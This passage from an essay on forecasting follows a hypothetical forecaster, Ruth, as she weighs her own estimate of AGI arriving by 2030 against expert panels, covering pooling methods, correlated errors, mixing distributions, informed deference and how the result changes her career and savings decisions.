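The average is 25 percent. The three definitions differ, and only the Institute's limits the cost, so the figures are approximate. Ruth leaves out the large survey of machine learning researchers because, as Portfolio notes, its data were more than 18 months old when it was published. She leaves out the survey of Anthropic's staff because it asked about different milestones.

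### Her errors and the overlap

The weighting formula depends on the size of Ruth's typical error relative to the panel's and on the correlation between their errors. To estimate both, she could take 20 questions about AI that forecasters answered in 2025 and whose results she doesn't know, and answer them using only what people knew at the time. If her typical error turned out to be one and a half times the panel's and the errors were uncorrelated, her weight would be 0.31.

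Her errors and the panel's are probably related. Todd, whose argument persuaded her, joined the Institute's panel in August 2025, and both he and Kokotajlo's team follow METR's measurements. If the correlation is 0.4, the weight on her view falls to about one fifth, and she and the panel would miss in the same direction on about 13 questions out of 20, compared with 10 if their errors were unrelated. A difference of three could easily be luck, so the exercise can only rule out extreme correlations. Her accuracy on one-year questions may also differ from her accuracy on AGI.

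Members of a panel can also rely on the same evidence as each other. In November 2026 METR's report on Anthropic led the AI Futures Project to bring its dates forward, and thezvi describes new predictions by Paul Christiano as another reaction to it. Then Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped develop modern AI, warned European leaders that people could lose control of AI within three years. *Кръстникът на съвременния AI*, a Bulgarian news report from 24 Chasa, says he had expected such dangers in about a decade until he learned of Christiano's forecasts. If Ruth added the AI Futures Project, Christiano and Hinton to her panel as independent forecasters, she would count METR's report three times. Hinton may have checked Christiano's reasoning, so his agreement is worth something, but much less than an independent forecast.

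### Pooling, and testing the result

With a weight of one fifth, linear pooling gives:

(1/5 × 60%) + (4/5 × 25%) = 32%

For log-odds pooling, Ruth's odds are 1.5 and the panel's are 1/3:

1.5^(1/5) × (1/3)^(4/5) ≈ 0.45, or about 31%

She then changes one choice at a time.

| What Ruth changes | Linear | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 31% |
| Equal weights for herself and the panel | 42.5% | 41% |
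| No weight for herself | 25% | 25% |
| Her impression is 45% | 29% | 29% |
| Her impression is 75% | 35% | 34% |
| The panel is only the Institute's experts (5%) | 16% | 9% |
| The panel is only Kokotajlo (50%) | 52% | 52% |
| Kokotajlo's figure rises to 85% | 41% | 41% |

Raising the weight Ruth gives her own view from zero to one half adds about 17 percentage points to her estimate, while replacing the Institute's experts with Kokotajlo adds 36. So she should spend more time deciding whom to include than refining that weight.

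The last row adjusts for the METR report, which appeared after the three forecasts. Ruth guesses that Kokotajlo would now say 85 percent, but updating only his forecast would mix one new forecast with two old ones. If she supposes instead that the report should double everyone's odds, the three figures become 9.5, 33 and 67 percent, and the pooled result is again 41 percent. This correction makes sense only if her own 60 percent already reflects the report. Because she is guessing how much the report should change the other forecasts, she keeps both 32 and 41 percent in mind.

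### Mix the distributions instead of averaging the dates

So far Ruth has pooled probabilities for one date. Averaging the forecasters' median dates instead can mislead, and the table shows why, using two invented forecasters with equal weight. If one forecaster's median is 2031 and another's is 2050, the average is between 2040 and 2041.

| When AGI arrives | Early forecaster | Late forecaster | Mixture |
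|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 to 2031 | 50% | 3% | 26.5% |
| 2032 to 2036 | 25% | 6% | 15.5% |
| 2037 to 2041 | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| 2042 to 2046 | 5% | 13% | 9% |
| 2047 to 2051 | 3% | 25% | 14% |
| Later or never | 9% | 45% | 27% |

The average date falls in the least likely of the five-year periods, and neither forecaster gives that period more than 8 percent. Someone who heard only "about 2040" might plan for a decade without AGI, even though the chance of AGI by the end of 2031 is more than one in four under the mixture.

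Averaging all the percentiles doesn't solve the problem. Ruth would average the dates by which each forecaster reaches 10 percent, then 20 percent, and so on. If each forecaster spreads the probability evenly within a period, this gives only an 8 percent chance by the end of 2031. *Forecast combinations* (2022) explains that averaging percentiles gives the same mean as a mixture but usually a narrower distribution, while a mixture keeps the forecasters' disagreement and may have several peaks.

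Averaging percentiles can still work better than mixing. *Forecast combinations* cites a finding that it does when the individual forecasts have large biases. If Ruth thought the early forecaster was always too early and the late one always too late, she should conclude that the truth probably lies between them. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* compares the same two methods for predicting epidemics, where forecasters also have to interpret their disagreement. Forecasters of AGI often disagree because they hold rival theories, for instance about whether AI will speed up its own development. If one theory is right and Ruth doesn't know which, she should mix the forecasts.

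A mixture can also be too cautious. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves that a linear pool of well-calibrated forecasts is underconfident, and that the underconfidence grows as the forecasts disagree more. If Ruth knew that her forecasters were well calibrated about AGI, she would have a reason to narrow her mixture, but nobody can know that yet.

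Mixing also lets Ruth combine forecasts she can't average, such as 2031 and "never", by giving each a probability. She can use the spread of forecasts within a group too, which the median doesn't show. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median forecasts for AI were low, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected it to score at least 60 percent on a hard programming test by 2030.

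### What should change the weight

Ruth's view should get more weight if her forecasting record is better than the panel's. Todd, for example, predicted in 2025 that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. Most of the panel expected even less. AI had scored 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Todd's view therefore deserves more weight than theirs, but his forecast was also too low, so adding it to theirs would have corrected little of their mistake.

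According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, other forecasters' median prediction for the same test at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. On a cybersecurity test, they predicted 62 percent and the result was 82. Ruth should therefore compare her forecasts with those of the forecasters on her panel, over many questions, before she decides that experts always underestimate progress.

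Private information should also increase the weight she gives her own view, but only on the question it bears on. Suppose her firm has tested AI on clients' accounts and she has seen how often it needed correcting. The panel hasn't seen those results, which are evidence about accountancy but much weaker evidence about whether AI will outperform professionals in *every* office occupation. She can ask herself whether the panel's members would change their forecasts if she showed them the results. If they wouldn't, the results are no reason to give her own view more weight.

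Hours of study matter more than they might seem to, because experts don't necessarily spend long on a forecast. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that in its early rounds, the Institute's experts took a median of 44 minutes to complete a survey containing several questions, and Todd calls his own answers rushed. The experts brought years of knowledge to the survey, but if Ruth has spent 100 hours on this one question, they haven't necessarily thought harder than she has about AI's timing. Her hours should count only to the extent that they have made her more accurate, and 100 hours of reading one side may not have done that.

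If Ruth found her argument, the replies to it and most of her facts in one circle of writers, her errors will resemble theirs. If that circle also supplied much of her panel, the correlation between her errors and the panel's might be 0.6 instead of 0.4. The weight on her own view would then drop from about 20 percent to 7. She can raise it by finding evidence that the circle doesn't use, but not by reading more of what the circle writes.

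She should also try to state the case for 2050 well enough that the economist would endorse it. One reader of *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk* complained that prominent people in the debate rarely describe their opponents' position in terms those opponents would accept. Ruth could pass this test and still be wrong, since the participants in the adversarial collaboration summarised each other fairly well and still disagreed. But if she fails, her 60 percent leaves out evidence she hasn't understood, so failing should lower the weight she gives her own view more than passing should raise it.

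### Aren't these weights just guesses?

Ruth's 32 percent relies on a guessed correlation, one extrapolated forecast and a test with 20 questions, so a critic could fairly say that it only looks like a measurement. The figure can mislead her if its precision makes her surer than she was before, or if she adjusts the inputs until she likes the result.

But she can't avoid giving her own view a weight, which is 1 if she ignores the panel and 0 if she adopts its figure. If she decides that nobody knows and carries on as before, she acts as though AGI by 2030 were too unlikely to matter, which is a stronger claim than any of her three sources makes.

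Because her weight is a guess, she can try a range of weights. Those from one tenth to one third give results from 28.5 to about 37 percent. She can also use equal weights, which *A review of predictive uncertainty estimation with machine learning* (2022) describes as hard to beat in practice. If she counts herself as one forecaster among four, she gets 34 percent. But equal weights give an uninformed forecaster as much influence as a good one. *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* mentions this problem and cites research in which averaging only the best performers reduced the error. For AGI, though, nobody knows who the best performers are, so 34 percent is a sensible check on her 32.

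### Broad timelines and informed deference

In *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, Ord argues that most people should spread their credence over a wide range of dates for AGI and plan for all of it, rather than try to decide whether it will come early or late. He says that to justify a narrow range, you would have to think your peers rarely see things more clearly than you do, when in fact they do so half the time. He thinks it would be reasonable to simply mix the forecasts that Kokotajlo and two other specialists, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, made in 2023.

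Ord also shows how much information is lost when a forecast is reduced to a single date. Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 implied a 28 percent chance that transformative AI would arrive in the current American presidential term, 35 percent in the next, 13 percent in the one after and 24 percent after that. Under this forecast, a government that planned only for the most likely term would have an almost two-thirds chance of being unprepared.

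He is right about the width, but Ruth can't tell from a wide range where to put most of her credence. Ord and Kokotajlo both have very broad distributions, but Ord gives 20 percent and Kokotajlo 50 percent to roughly the same few years. To choose a figure between them, she has to weigh their reasons or their reliability.

All three of her sources know more about AI than she does, but she would still need her own judgement to pick one and copy its number. Copying the superforecasters, for example, would mean deciding that a general forecasting record matters more than the inside knowledge of someone who runs a laboratory. She could avoid that decision by rolling a die, but then she would plan around 5, 20 or 50 percent, and a figure picked at random will on average be further from the truth than the mean of all three.

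Blind deference also leaves Ruth unable to respond to news. If she had copied Ord's 20 percent without learning his reasons, she couldn't have told whether METR's report should change it. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, he explains that AI has improved most on tasks where a computer can check the answer. An AI learning to run a café this way would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. Knowing this, Ruth can watch for AI becoming good at an accountant's judgement calls. If it does, part of Ord's case for a later date has failed, and she can raise his figure without waiting for him to do so.

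This kind of informed deference seems the best policy for someone in Ruth's position. She gives most of the weight to other people, but she studies their arguments closely enough to know why they disagree. She doesn't have to build her own model of computing power and investment, and she still has an opinion of her own to report, which guards against herding. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* advises people to name their sources when they give a date. Ruth could say that her own reasoning gives 60 percent, and that she lowers that to 32 percent after giving four fifths of the weight to three named forecasts.

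### When the number changes a plan

Suppose Ruth is considering a two-year tax qualification that costs $20,000. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, it will add $40,000 to her earnings, and if AGI has arrived, it will add nothing. With p as her credence in AGI by 2030, the expected gain is:

(1 − p) × $40,000 − $20,000

She expects to lose $4,000 if her credence is 60 percent and to gain $7,200 if it is 32 percent. Listening to the panel changes her plan because it moves her credence across the break-even point of 50 percent.

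She is also thinking of moving some savings out of an investment she can't sell quickly. This would cost her $1,000 in lost returns, but if AGI arrived by 2030 and she lost her job, it would save her $10,000 by sparing her a hurried sale of her flat. Assuming AGI by 2030 would certainly put her out of work, she should move the money if her credence in it is above 10 percent. The expected gain is $5,000 at 60 percent and $2,200 at 32 percent, so she should move it either way. 80,000 Hours makes the same point with the example of an aeroplane that 30 percent of experts expect to explode, which nobody should board just because the other 70 percent disagree.

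The same arithmetic applies to longer projects. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have much effect, so his one in five chance of transformative AI by then leaves the project with 80 percent of its value. A project that would be useful only if AGI hadn't arrived by the end of 2030 would keep 40 percent of its value at Ruth's 60 percent credence, and 68 percent at her 32 percent credence. To match a quick alternative, it would have to be worth 2.5 times as much before this discount at the higher credence, but only about 1.5 times as much at the lower. If it were worth ten times as much, she should choose it at either credence.

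Ord adds in the interview that individuals needn't each prepare for every date, as long as somebody is working on each possibility. That is good advice for people trying to reduce the risks of AI, since others can make up for a bet that fails. Ruth has more reason to want a plan that works tolerably well whether AGI comes early or late, because nobody will replace her income if she loses it.

Her range of estimates is now narrow enough to make both decisions. She should take the qualification whether her credence is 32 or 41 percent, and that would change only if Kokotajlo were the only expert on her panel. She should move her savings unless she relies on the Institute's experts alone and uses log-odds pooling, which gives 9 percent. She can also pay for the qualification one year at a time. After paying the first $10,000, she should continue unless her credence has risen above 75 percent,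 because the remaining cost is then a quarter of what she stands to gain.
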